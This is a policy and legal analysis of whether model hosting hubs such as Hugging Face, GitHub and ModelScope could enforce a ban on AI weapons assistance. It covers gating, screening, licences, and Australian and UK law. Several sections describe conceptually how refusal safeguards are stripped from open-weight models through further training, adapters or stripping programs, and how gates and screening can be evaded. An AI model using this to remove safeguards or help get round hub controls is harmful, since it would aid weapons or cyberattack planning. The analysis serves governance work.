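# Model hosting platforms as enforcement points for bans on AI weapons assistance

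## Hosting platforms, stripped models and the duty to verify

A model hosting platform, or hub, is a website where people upload and download AI models. The best known is Hugging Face, an American company, and its main Chinese counterpart is ModelScope. GitHub, a site for sharing software, also hosts models and the code for working with them. Most of the material on these sites is harmless, such as tools that sort text, recognise objects, draw pictures or chat. But some of the models have safeguards that someone has deliberately removed.

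Those models would be a problem for any agreement between states to stop AI from helping people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A state that signed would have to keep its promise and also convince the other parties that it was doing so, which arms controllers call verification. It could try to do both by ordering the hubs to restrict, examine or delete the models. How effective that would be depends on how models work and how they spread.

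### Weights, refusals and how they come undone

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what output the model produces for a given input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it sees every request and can filter answers, watch for suspicious use and ban customers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a review with advisers from 30 countries, describes this layering of safeguards as defence in depth, with training first, then filters around the model, then monitoring after release.

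An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can't enforce safeguards outside the model on downloaded copies, so its only remaining safeguards are any that were trained into the weights.

A model's built-in safeguards are mostly trained refusals. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse such requests. Developers also write attacks designed to draw out harmful answers and train the model to refuse those too. This training makes the model tend to refuse, but the dangerous knowledge may remain in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further or editing the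 weights directly.

A derivative is any model made by changing, merging or compressing an existing one. A stripped model is a derivative whose maker has deliberately removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Makers call these models "uncensored" or "abliterated". Stripping adds no knowledge, so the danger depends on how capable the original was, and the originals have become good. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. By December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a gap of about three months, though in October Epoch AI, a research group, had found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

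In their review, Bengio and colleagues call protections for open-weight models immature overall and offer little encouragement that developers can build weights that resist tampering. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous material, but others have reversed the effect with very little further training. Leaving the material out of the training data looks more robust, and seems to work better against complex harms such as weapons development than against simple ones such as offensive text. But the datasets are so large that developers can't easily be sure they have removed everything.

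The same review reports that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is limited evidence about weapons, because an image generator can produce the abuse material by itself, while making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

### One model's route from release to laptop

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron by uploading its weights to a hub, along with a licence and a page describing what the model can do. Before anyone has a copy, the hub could examine the model or ask downloaders who they are. Thousands of people download Heron in the first week, and the hub cannot take back their copies.

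One of them strips it and uploads the result from a separate account as "Heron Uncensored". For a hub that wants to stop stripped models this is probably the best moment: the file is new, few people have it, and the name gives it away. (An uploader who expected a ban would presumably choose a duller name.)

The full-size Heron needs expensive hardware, so redistributors, accounts that repackage other people's models, make compressed copies. They store each weight at lower numerical precision, which shrinks the file until it fits an ordinary computer, with some loss of quality. Redistributors often publish several sizes, and more than one may compress the same model. The result may be a dozen files under different owners, none of which matches the stripped original byte for byte. If the hub deletes "Heron Uncensored", it still has to find these copies.

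Repackaging of this sort is normal and accounts for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, lmstudio-community, an account that supplies ready-to-run copies, drew 16.4% of downloads, while DeepSeek, the most popular original developer, drew 9.6%. These figures cover models of every kind and don't measure downloads of stripped ones in particular. They do show that a rule aimed only at developers would miss the accounts from which many people get their models.

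Heron finally reaches a local app, a program that runs models on the user's own machine. Many such apps have a search box that fetches models straight from a hub, so the user never has to visit the hub's website. The app still has to request the download from the hub's servers, and that request is the hub's last chance to intervene. After that, Heron works without an internet connection, and no company logs the questions or filters the answers.

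Somebody could also have passed the files on at any point by another route, such as a different hub, a private server or a disk in the post, and the first hub would have no record of it.

### Gating, screening and removal

A hub has three main tools. Gating makes a user meet a condition before downloading, which can be anything from a click to an identity check. Screening means examining a model, at upload or later, to decide whether a rule applies to it. Removal means deleting a model from the hub or disabling access to it. They put the burden on different people:

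| | Hub | Uploader | Downloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | Decides which models need a gate, runs the check, keeps the records | Accepts a smaller audience; may have to approve requests | Clicks, gives a name or proves an identity |
| Screening | Examines files and answers for its mistakes | May have to declare what the model derives from, and wait | Usually notices nothing |
| Removal | Takes the model down, looks for copies, hears appeals | Loses the page and its audience | Looks elsewhere or goes without; keeps any copy already made |

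Gating is only as effective as the condition users must meet to get access. A checkbox records that someone accepted the terms, but it stops nobody. An identity check might deter people who intend to misuse a model, but it would also deter many legitimate students and researchers, as well as people whose documents the hub cannot check.

The number of models makes screening difficult. Longpre and colleagues counted 1.88 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, and by September 2026 the company had more than 3 million. If the two counts are comparable, the site gained about 3,000 models a day, net of deletions. No staff could examine that many by hand, so screening has to be largely automatic or limited to a small selection of models. A hub can only remove models it has found, so removal depends on screening or outside complaints.

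### What the states would be promising

A weapons-assistance prohibition here means a rule between states that AI must not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. It would cover help with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and cyber assistance such as finding a way into a hospital's network and writing the program that disables it.

The line is harder to draw for cyber weapons. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is useful for both legitimate work and attacks. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help people fix them or exploit them, so a ban on everything useful to an attacker would also cover much ordinary security work.

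The rule is also hard to translate into orders for hubs, because it forbids help that occurs when a person uses a model, while hubs deal in files. A stripped model that nobody has downloaded has helped no one, and a model with its refusals intact may still help somebody who words the request cleverly. Before a government could give hubs an order, it would have to define which files the ban covers, such as every stripped model or only those above some level of ability in biology or hacking.

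No such agreement between states appears to be in force as of December 2026. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons already forbid states to help anyone acquire those weapons, but they long predate language models. Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that governments and international bodies had set up a small number of frameworks for general-purpose AI, mostly on transparency and risk assessment. The prohibition is therefore hypothetical, and its wording is undecided.

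That wording matters because international lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct, under which a state must take reasonable measures, from obligations of result, under which it must bring about a particular outcome. Suppose a state requires every hub on its territory to screen for stripped models, inspects the hubs and fines those that fail. Somebody in that state then gets "Heron Uncensored" from a server abroad and uses it to plan an attack. The state has probably met a duty of conduct, but if its duty was to ensure that no one on its territory gets such help, it is in breach however hard it tried.

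The two duties also require different proof. A state can document its measures with laws, inspection reports and removal records. To prove a result, it would have to show that something did not happen on millions of private computers, many of them offline. Hub enforcement looks much more promising for the duty of conduct, although rival governments would still have to agree on what "reasonable" means.

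### Who owns the hubs, and who can give them orders

Hugging Face is the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models, according to Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work there. Its size supports that description. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports that it has more than 3 million models, more than 18 million users, and over 200,000 companies among its customers and visitors.

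Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published those numbers on 3 September 2026 when he announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The purchase has not closed, and on 4 December EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) described it as still subject to regulatory clearance. The US Justice Department is making inquiries. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) says officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the hub to hurt rivals. The antitrust worry and the hope of enforcing a weapons ban through Hugging Face both arise because a great deal of traffic passes through one company.

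It is hard to tell how a change of owner would affect enforcement. Nvidia is far larger and could pay for a lot of screening, and Huang lists safety and model evaluation among the things it could help improve. He also promises that the site will stay open and keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder", but any serious duty to remove models would limit that promise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, considers the hub's neutrality between chips and cloud providers a big reason why people use it. Nvidia seems to have anticipated possible regulation. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the company's stock-market filing, lists a new warning to investors that governments could restrict open-source models and so affect the platform.

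Hugging Face is legally an American company with or without Nvidia. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) identify it as a Delaware corporation, place its agreements with users under New York law and require users to comply with US export controls and sanctions. ConductAtlas' *New York Law Governs Agreement* (2026), an entry from a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that the New York clause was still in place in May 2026.

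GitHub is also American. Microsoft owns it, and ConductAtlas quotes a clause that puts GitHub's user agreement under US federal and California law. GitHub had more than 180 million users and 630 million projects in October 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub*. It is far larger than the other hubs, but most of its projects are ordinary software.

ModelScope is the one on the other side. China Daily's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) credits its founding to Alibaba, the technology group from Hangzhou, and the China Computer Federation, a professional society. China Daily does not name a legal owner, but a platform that Chinese organisations run from Hangzhou answers to Chinese law, at least for what it does in China. It had over 140,000 models in January 2026, roughly a twentieth of Hugging Face's later total, and over 20 million users. (Each hub counts its own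 users, so comparisons between them are rough.)

Which governments can give a hub orders depends on where the company has its seat, staff and servers, and on where it does business. A choice-of-law clause only settles which law governs disputes between the hub and its users. The US government can give orders directly to Hugging Face and GitHub, and the Chinese government can give them to ModelScope. An agreement that included both governments would therefore cover all three hubs, while one that left out either would leave a large hub uncovered.

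### Why hubs look like the right place, and why they may not be

Enforcing a ban through hosting platforms is attractive because there are few platforms and very many users. Supervising every person with a capable model on a laptop would require powers few countries would accept, while supervising three companies requires a law and an inspectorate. The companies also already have much of the necessary control. Hugging Face, for example, reserves the right to remove any user's content at its sole discretion if it has a concern about it.

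Downloads are also concentrated within the hubs. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared repeatedly, so this gave only 2,875 distinct models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A hub that closely examined a few thousand of its most popular models would have covered about half of its downloads.

But popularity may be a poor guide to danger. The main sample from the same records left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. That excluded more than a million models, over half the total, which together made up just 2.4% of downloads. Their exclusion hardly matters for a study of the market, but it might matter a lot for a weapons ban, since a person planning an attack needs only one copy of a model, even an obscure one.

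The more basic objection is that model files are easy to copy. Under Hugging Face's terms, anyone who makes a model public grants every other user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to reproduce it, distribute it and make derivatives through the site. When an account closes, the company tries to delete that account's own models within 90 days but leaves copies that other users have made. A law could override these terms for models on Hugging Face's own servers, but it could not remove copies that people had already downloaded to their computers.

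Even if a hub removed every stripped model, the original Heron would still be there, lawful and popular, and anyone with the skill could strip it again. Removal therefore does most against people who would use a stripped model if it were easy to find, but who could not make one and would not look far for one. Supporters of hub enforcement tend to think this group is large and includes most would-be amateurs. Sceptics think that anyone determined enough to attempt a weapon would also find a stripped model.

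## What the platforms' own rules prohibit

If hubs' existing upload rules covered help with weapons, a state that joined a ban on AI weapons assistance could start by making its hubs enforce them. The rules of Hugging Face and GitHub cover parts of the problem, mainly malicious code and terrorism. But much of their wording deals with other harms, such as abuse imagery and harassment, and applies poorly to language models whose safeguards have been removed.

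Each hub's rules also apply only on its own site. ModelScope sets its own terms, and so does Ollama, a program for running models locally that has an online library of downloadable models. These sites may not all prohibit the same things, and someone who can't get a model stripped of its safeguards from Hugging Face might find it on one of the other two.

### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas began tracking it in May 2026 and had recorded no changes as of its last capture on 21 October 2026. The policy is part of the terms of service, as ConductAtlas notes, so a user who breaks it also breaks a contract with the company.

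The clause closest to AI weapons assistance covers attacks on computers. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes its ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The same passage bars content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", such as malware and viruses.

"Malicious code" can mean a virus in a model file that infects the computer of whoever downloads it, or a virus that the model writes for its user. Hugging Face checks for the first kind. eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, reports that a partner company, Protect AI, scans models for malicious code and that users can see the results before they download. A model stripped of its safeguards could pass that scan and still write effective ransomware.

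The wording on physical weapons is looser. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes bans on content that harms individuals or groups, terrorist content and content that glorifies violence. Neither these clauses nor the ones on malicious code name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none of them mentions removed safeguards. Hugging Face could still act against a model tuned to help with nerve agents by treating it as harmful or terrorist content, or by citing a law it breaks. But a moderator would have to base that argument on general wording, and the ban on glorifying violence wouldn't cover a model that only explains how to grow a pathogen.

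Even before anyone complains, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material", according to ConductAtlas. It labels this a duty on Australian users, but the sentence it quotes has no such limit. The duty depends on what someone could do with the content, whereas the clause on unauthorised access depends on what the content is designed for. On a strict reading, good intentions would not excuse an uploader who released a model stripped of its safeguards that readily writes instructions for terrorists. However, the duty is vague about which steps are enough, and it would probably not cover helping someone poison a person over a private grudge.

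Hugging Face has also kept considerable discretion. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes a clause that lets the company moderate other types of content as machine learning advances, with consent as "a core value". Hugging Face has emphasized consent since at least *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), in which it also promised to intervene "only when necessary" in conflicts between users and the owners of repositories (a repository is the page and files for one project). Consent is a sensible test for a deepfake, because a particular person could have agreed to it or refused, but it helps a moderator much less with a model that explains nerve agents.

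A case usually starts with a report. Hugging Face's *Moderation* describes a form on which the reporter picks a category (ethical, legal, faulty files or other) and describes the problem. Submitting the form opens a public discussion. That may suit a complaint about bias or missing credit, but it is awkward for a dangerous model, because anyone who reads the complaint learns where the model is and has reason to think it works.

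Hugging Face's own staff then decide what to do. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes measures that range from asking the uploader for changes to closing the account. In between, staff can remove the content from rankings, mark it as unsuitable for some audiences or disable access to it. The milder measures would leave the weights available to download, so a state counting "enforcement actions" would need to know which measures the count included.

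An uploader who disagrees can email the company's legal team. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle content, users can then take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right* quotes a commitment from Hugging Face to take part in good faith. Appeals are valuable because any large screening effort will catch harmless models. They would be harder to run for weapons cases, where the best evidence that a model is dangerous might be answers that nobody should circulate.

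### How GitHub judges a project in context

GitHub's rule on AI tools prohibits projects that encourage or support the use of language models and other synthetic-media tools to create sexual material involving minors, violent extremist content, or sexually explicit media of people who have not consented. The rule does not list weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, though instructions for a chemical attack might count as extremist content if they served a terrorist cause.

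GitHub examines a project in context to decide whether it breaks the rule. Its moderators may consider how the developers configure and market the project, its documentation, its links to outside sites and the support its maintainers give. Suppose two projects contain the same face-swapping program. One has a plain manual and a link to a film-editing course, while the other has a gallery of undressed celebrities and a maintainer who answers questions about how to make more. GitHub could remove the second and keep the first without running either program.

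This approach takes little work and spares legitimate tools that somebody might abuse. It is weakest against a careful uploader, who can write a bland description and keep incriminating discussions elsewhere. It also depends partly on evidence that builds up over time, such as support threads, so it should work better on an established project than on a new upload.

GitHub's general acceptable use policy bars content that directly supports unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns, for example by delivering malicious programs or running the servers that control infected machines. But the ban applies only where the content had "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose prior to the abuse occurring". Dual-use content has both legitimate and harmful uses. The exception protects security researchers, who publish working attack code so that others can test their own systems. It would also protect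 most stripped models, because few are part of an active campaign and almost any uploader can point to defensive uses.

GitHub allows terrorist material for good reasons, including research and training data, if users keep it to a minimum and give it a clear context. Even then, GitHub may remove the material if it decides that someone could misuse it. A similar power over AI models would be far wider than the AI rule, since people could misuse almost any capable model.

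GitHub can also suspend accounts, and it has a process for users who want to appeal and ask for reinstatement.

### Five cases

The limits of these rules are easier to see in particular cases. Take Heron again, the imaginary open-weight model that somebody has stripped.

If the uploader advertises "Heron Uncensored" as a tool for breaking into company networks, Hugging Face has good grounds to remove it, because the advertisement is evidence of what the model is for. It appears to have done so at least once. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in October the platform took down a stripped model whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber work. GitHub's position is less clear. Its AI rule doesn't mention hacking, and the uploader could say that the tool is for companies that hire people to attack their own systems, which is an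 ordinary and lawful business. If the advertisement offered help with nerve agents instead, Hugging Face would have to rely on its clauses about harm, terrorism and illegality.

Now suppose the same uploader posts the same weights with a neutral description: "Heron with fewer refusals, for research and fiction." The model is just as able to write malware, but Hugging Face's ban on content designed for unauthorised access no longer clearly applies. As Stokel-Walker points out, stripping a model of its refusals doesn't necessarily mean that its maker designed it for attacks. The developer of one stripping program told him that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". The clause on generating malicious code could still apply, but if it covers every model that can write malware on request, it also covers most good coding models. The neutral description also deprives GitHub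 of the most obvious evidence.

A hub that has removed a model could easily recognise a second upload of the same weights, because the files are identical. The rules don't make clear whether a removal applies to the weights themselves or only to how the uploader presented them. A ban on weapons assistance would have to settle this, since it would do little if people could evade it by editing a model's description.

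Neither Hugging Face's clauses on design and terrorism nor GitHub's AI rule clearly covers biology models that never had safeguards. Some of these models learn from DNA or protein sequences and output more sequences, which researchers use to study disease or design drugs. Because the models don't hold conversations, their developers may never have trained them to refuse anything. Such a model isn't marketed for harm, but it could be more useful to a skilled weapons-maker than a chatbot that produces profanity. A new rule against removed safeguards would not cover it either, because it had none to remove.

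The fourth upload is an adapter, a small add-on file of numbers that changes a larger model's behaviour when a user loads the two together. An adapter that suppresses Heron's refusals can't answer questions by itself, and Heron may be hosted on another hub. Hugging Face's terms define content broadly enough to include data and software, so the company could remove the adapter. But a hub that tests files one at a time couldn't tell what the adapter does until it combined it with the right model. GitHub's contextual approach suits this case better because a project's links and instructions would usually show what the file is for.

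Finally, someone might upload a program that strips refusals from models but contains no model. This is ordinary software, the kind usually hosted on GitHub. If the documentation recommends it for making abuse imagery, GitHub can remove it under the AI rule. If the documentation describes it only as a way to reduce refusals, that rule doesn't seem to cover it, and the clause on active attacks doesn't apply. The program arguably matters more to a weapons ban than any single stripped model, because people can reuse it on the next model released. But researchers also study how refusals work by switching them off. Andrew Arditi, whose work helped establish the scientific basis for stripping, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the matter.

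Both hubs judge uploads mainly by their purpose, which explains most of these results and is a reasonable way to run a site full of dual-use software. A ban on weapons assistance depends more on what an upload enables people to do. In an earlier post on openness, Hugging Face committed to looking more broadly at where a model or dataset came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. None of these criteria measures what the model can do, and the last applies only after someone has used it.

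### How gating works today

Gating looks like a promising compromise for the harder cases, because a hub could keep the biology model available to laboratories while stopping anonymous downloads. On Hugging Face, however, the people who upload the models control the gates.

Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes how a model's author can restrict access to its files. New models are ungated by default, but the author can turn on gating in the settings. Anyone who wants the files must then log in and agree to share their username and email address with the author. The author can add questions to the form, such as the user's company, country or intended use, and a checkbox for accepting certain conditions. Approval is automatic unless the author changes the setting, so users get the files as soon as they submit the form.

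An author who wants more control can choose to review each request manually. Meta's *Hugging Face*, its instructions for downloading Llama models, describes a review of this kind, in which users fill in their information, accept the licence and wait for a decision that can take a few days. Organisations can also put several models behind a single request. Under Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, one approval gives access to every model in the collection, including any that the organisation adds later. This is convenient for users, but the organisation may be approving them for models that don't exist yet.

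None of these steps includes an identity check by the hub. Hugging Face asks anyone opening an account for an email address, a password, a username and a full name. Its terms require the information to be accurate but don't mention an identity document. On a gate's form, users select their country from a list. Authors can also block people in the European Union, which Hugging Face enforces using IP addresses, which show roughly where a connection appears to come from. The content policy forbids using proxies to get round restrictions, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

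Model authors can check identities outside the hub. When Meta first released Llama 2, users had to apply on Meta's website, and Hugging Face's documentation explains how an author can connect an outside process to its access gate. The technical means for a serious identity check therefore already exist. A state could require one for certain models, although somebody would have to pay for it and decide whose documents to accept.

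The larger weakness is that a model's author decides whether to gate it, and a stripped model's author is the person who stripped it. Stokel-Walker found one stripped model whose files were available only to users who accepted conditions, but the uploader had chosen those conditions and was advertising how seldom the model refused harmful requests. A gate also applies only to the repository where its author set it up, so if somebody passes Heron's gate, strips the model and uploads the result, the new page starts with no gate.

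A gated model's author can download a list of everyone who has requested access, with their names, email addresses and request times. The list might help an investigator after an attack. It is weak proof to another government, because the names may be false and an author who revokes a user's access still cannot recover that user's copy.

### What developers' licences add

A model usually comes with its developer's licence, which may be more specific than the hub's policy. Meta's 2024 use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits activities that fall under US chemical and biological weapons laws. It also forbids users to circumvent or remove the model's safety measures. Someone who removes them breaks the licence even if the modified model's description is innocuous and nobody misuses the model.

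Many other open-weight models are released under standard software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let people modify and republish the work for any purpose, so stripping one of those models doesn't breach its licence. Some developers write their own terms. The Chinese developer Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, a model that several people have stripped, lists a licence named after the model. A hub that wanted to rely on licences would therefore have to read each model's licence, and might have to read several for a model merged from others.

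Hugging Face leaves these licences in force. Its terms require uploaders to confirm that they have the right to post their content, and bar both uploaders and the company from removing licence notices. Breaking a developer's licence can therefore also break Hugging Face's terms. The company has also acted on another party's terms before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder removed one of these models partly because political uses violated the terms of a separate piece of software, although similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

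Enforcing the licence, though, is up to the developer. Meta could sue over a stripped Llama, or send the hub a copyright complaint. On Hugging Face the uploader may respond with a counter-notification, and if that meets the legal requirements, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas. The developer must therefore be willing to go to court, possibly in another country, over a model it gives away. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A government that has promised other states to prevent weapons assistance is not a party to the licence, and it can't make its compliance depend on whether a company in California or Beijing chooses to sue.

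### What a hub may do and what it does

Hugging Face's terms give it enough discretion over content to remove every stripped model, and allow it to close the uploaders' accounts without giving a reason or notice. This is useful to a state that wants to impose a duty on the hub, because uploaders would have little basis for claiming that their contract protected them. The law would mainly have to define the models concerned and require the hub to do what its terms already permit.

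A platform's own rules are a weak basis for a promise to another state, however, because the company can change them. Changes to Hugging Face's terms take effect ten days after it posts them. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will have a say in any new version. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he recently co-wrote an open letter in favour of open weights. He may well support a narrow rule on weapons too, but a foreign government could hardly treat that as a commitment.

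A rule's text also doesn't show whether anyone applies it. After the October removal, the same uploader still had other stripped models on Hugging Face, and the company didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had taken down one openly advertised attack model and not others. It may have had a good reason, or it may have received a complaint about only that model. To find out, another government would need to see the reports the company received, what its staff decided in each case and how long the files stayed up in the meantime.

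## What laws already require of model hosts

Governments can impose legal duties on model hubs instead of relying on the hubs' own rules. Many already regulate how websites handle files their users upload, and Australia explicitly regulates model hubs. Legislators wrote these laws mostly with abuse images, terrorist propaganda and hacking tools in mind, and none of the main laws requires a hub to remove a model simply because it can help someone build a weapon. A few could already apply to some weapons cases, and others would need only a short amendment.

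### Australia's standard for model distribution platforms

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, first asked internet companies to write their own code. As eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) recounts, it rejected their draft in May 2023 because the safeguards were inadequate, and then wrote a binding standard itself. The standard took effect on 22 December 2024.

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as an internet service that lets users upload machine learning models and has making models available as one of its purposes. The standard applies wherever the service is based, but only so far as it serves people in Australia. Hugging Face clearly fits the definition, and ModelScope would too if Australians can use it.

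The duties vary with the material involved:

| Duty | What the hub must do | Material concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise misuse of each model; reserve the right to restrict or delete models | Child sexual exploitation, pro-terror |
| Misused models | Take appropriate action, such as limiting access, on learning that someone has used a model to make the material | Child sexual exploitation, pro-terror |
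| Repeat offenders | Close their accounts and stop them opening new ones | Child sexual exploitation, pro-terror |
| Disruption | Run systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to make or share the material | Child sexual exploitation, pro-terror |
| Breaches of terms | Have a process for ending a breach and reducing the risk of another | The same, plus extreme crime and violence |
| Complaints | Provide a reporting tool, investigate, and tell the complainant the outcome | All of the above, plus other crime and violence, and drugs |

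Most of these duties begin when the hub becomes aware of a problem, so it doesn't have to test every upload. The duty to disrupt and deter is broader. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) explains that a service can't avoid this duty by arguing that compliance is technically infeasible, but it only has to use automated technology where appropriate. The guidance suggests blocking certain search terms, using machine learning to find likely violations, and watching for banned users who return.

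eSafety originally wanted more. According to eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024), it dropped several duties for hubs after feedback that some were disproportionate and infeasible. Hubs no longer have to employ enough qualified safety staff, invest in new safety technology, assess possible safety features before making major changes, refer unresolved complaints to eSafety or tell users how to contact it.

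eSafety also narrowed what hubs must report. Its draft would have made them count the models that people could foreseeably use to make child abuse or pro-terror material. It accepted that hubs couldn't feasibly identify these, so a hub now counts only the models it has found in breach of its terms. Any weapons rule that required hubs to know which models could help an attacker would meet the same objection.

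The penalties are large enough to matter to most hubs. eSafety can ask a court for up to 30,000 penalty units per contravention by an individual, and five times that for a corporation. A unit was worth A$330 in December 2025, making the corporate maximum A$49.5 million per contravention. If eSafety sues a hub for failing to enforce its terms, the hub must produce evidence of what it did to enforce them.

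### How eSafety dealt with Hugging Face and GitHub

eSafety has used the standard against Hugging Face without going to court. It warned the company that Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. In November 2025, eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had responded by adding to its terms the duty on uploaders to minimise the risk of misuse. This explains why an American company's policy contains the Australian phrase "pro-terror material".

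The case suggests that one mid-sized country can change a global hub's rules for everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens to the models. In its announcement, eSafety said that Hugging Face must now enforce the new terms and could face penalties if it doesn't, but did not say how many models had been removed. Several months later, eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), a collection of internal briefings, still presented the amended terms as the achievement.

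GitHub argued in 2025 emails, which eSafety later released, that it wasn't a model distribution platform. It said that it blocks ordinary files over 100 MiB, that its separate system for large files has limits of 2 to 5 GiB, and that people mainly use the site for code and documentation. It also said that it couldn't detect misuse of models it didn't run.

eSafety replied that making models available need only be one purpose of a service, and that users could split a model into several files. It added that "models" includes code for training models or for using ones hosted elsewhere. GitHub still disputed the label in its next reply and asked for more discussion. The argument matters for a weapons ban because, on eSafety's reading, the standard could also apply to a program that strips refusals from models but contains no weights.

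### Whether the Australian standard could cover weapons

The rules on pro-terror material, which includes instructions for carrying out a terrorist act, apply most directly. Suppose someone in Melbourne uses "Heron Uncensored", the stripped version of the imaginary model Heron, to plan a chemical attack for a political cause. The model's instructions would probably count as pro-terror material, and the hub would have to act once it learned of them. A plan to disable a power grid's computers for the same cause might also count, because Australia's Criminal Code includes serious disruption of electronic systems among terrorist acts.

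This route is limited because it depends on motive. Under the Criminal Code, a terrorist act must be meant to advance a political, religious or ideological cause and to intimidate a government or the public. Instructions for making a nerve agent are the same whoever asks for them, so a moderator who sees only the instructions can't easily tell whether this route covers them. It wouldn't cover someone who wants to poison a relative, or most ransomware gangs.

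The standard's definition of crime and violence material fits better because it includes unjustified "detailed instruction in matters of crime or violence" and requires no political motive. But hubs have few duties over such material. They must investigate complaints about it, even when a model generated it, but their duty to act when a model is misused doesn't cover this material. If the instructions were bad enough to count as "extreme", the hub would have to respond to any breach of its terms. But there might be no breach, because under a note in the standard, most text a model generates on a user's own computer is outside the hub's service.

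eSafety could also try a more aggressive argument. Uploaders must have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk of pro-terror material, and someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals has done the opposite. A hub that knew this would arguably have to enforce its terms before anyone misused the model. A court might disagree, since "appropriate" depends partly on proportionality, and eSafety's dealings with Hugging Face and GitHub concentrated on child abuse material.

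As written, the standard covers some terrorist uses of a model and might cover stripped models more generally. An amendment could add weapons instructions to the existing duties without creating a new system, but justifying it would be harder. eSafety defended the current standard by saying it doesn't restrict lawful expression, because Australian law already forbids generating, accessing or distributing the material in question. That defence wouldn't work for a stripped language model that writes mostly lawful text.

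### The British offence for abuse-image generators

The UK has criminalised certain models themselves. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. The offence expressly covers programs and information in electronic form, so it would apply to a model's weights and probably to an adapter. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

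The offence was not in force when the Act became law on 29 April 2026. Only certain parts of the Act started on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In July, the government's legislation website still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

Once the offence is in force, a hub will not be liable for a user's upload if it did not know what the user had uploaded and promptly removes or disables it on finding out. This is fair to hubs, which can't inspect everything, but it gives them little reason to look, because a hub that screens its models must act on what it finds and would stay protected for longer by waiting for complaints. Company directors who consent to the offence can also be personally liable.

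This offence can't cover weapons assistance because it concerns only images. Parliament could copy its structure for a weapons offence, but what that offence covered would depend largely on the words "made or adapted". The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the existing offence targets people who optimise models for abuse imagery, and that developers won't commit it if other people misuse their models. An equivalent weapons offence would cover a model that someone had trained on papers about making pathogens more dangerous. It probably wouldn't cover a general chatbot whose maker had removed all its refusals, because nobody had adapted it for weapons in particular.

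A weapons offence would also need an exception for testing. The factsheet describes a power for ministers to let approved organisations possess the illegal image models to find out what they can do. Without a similar exception, a laboratory that checked suspicious models for a hub might commit a crime by possessing them.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a parallel offence for tools that make fake intimate images. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, another law firm's briefing, describes both offences as bans on making, possessing and supplying image generators.

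Ministers already have a broader power that might be more useful against AI weapons assistance. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since April, lets them extend the Online Safety Act to AI services to reduce illegal AI-generated content or the use of those services for "priority offences", which include terrorism crimes. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have proposed regulations by then.

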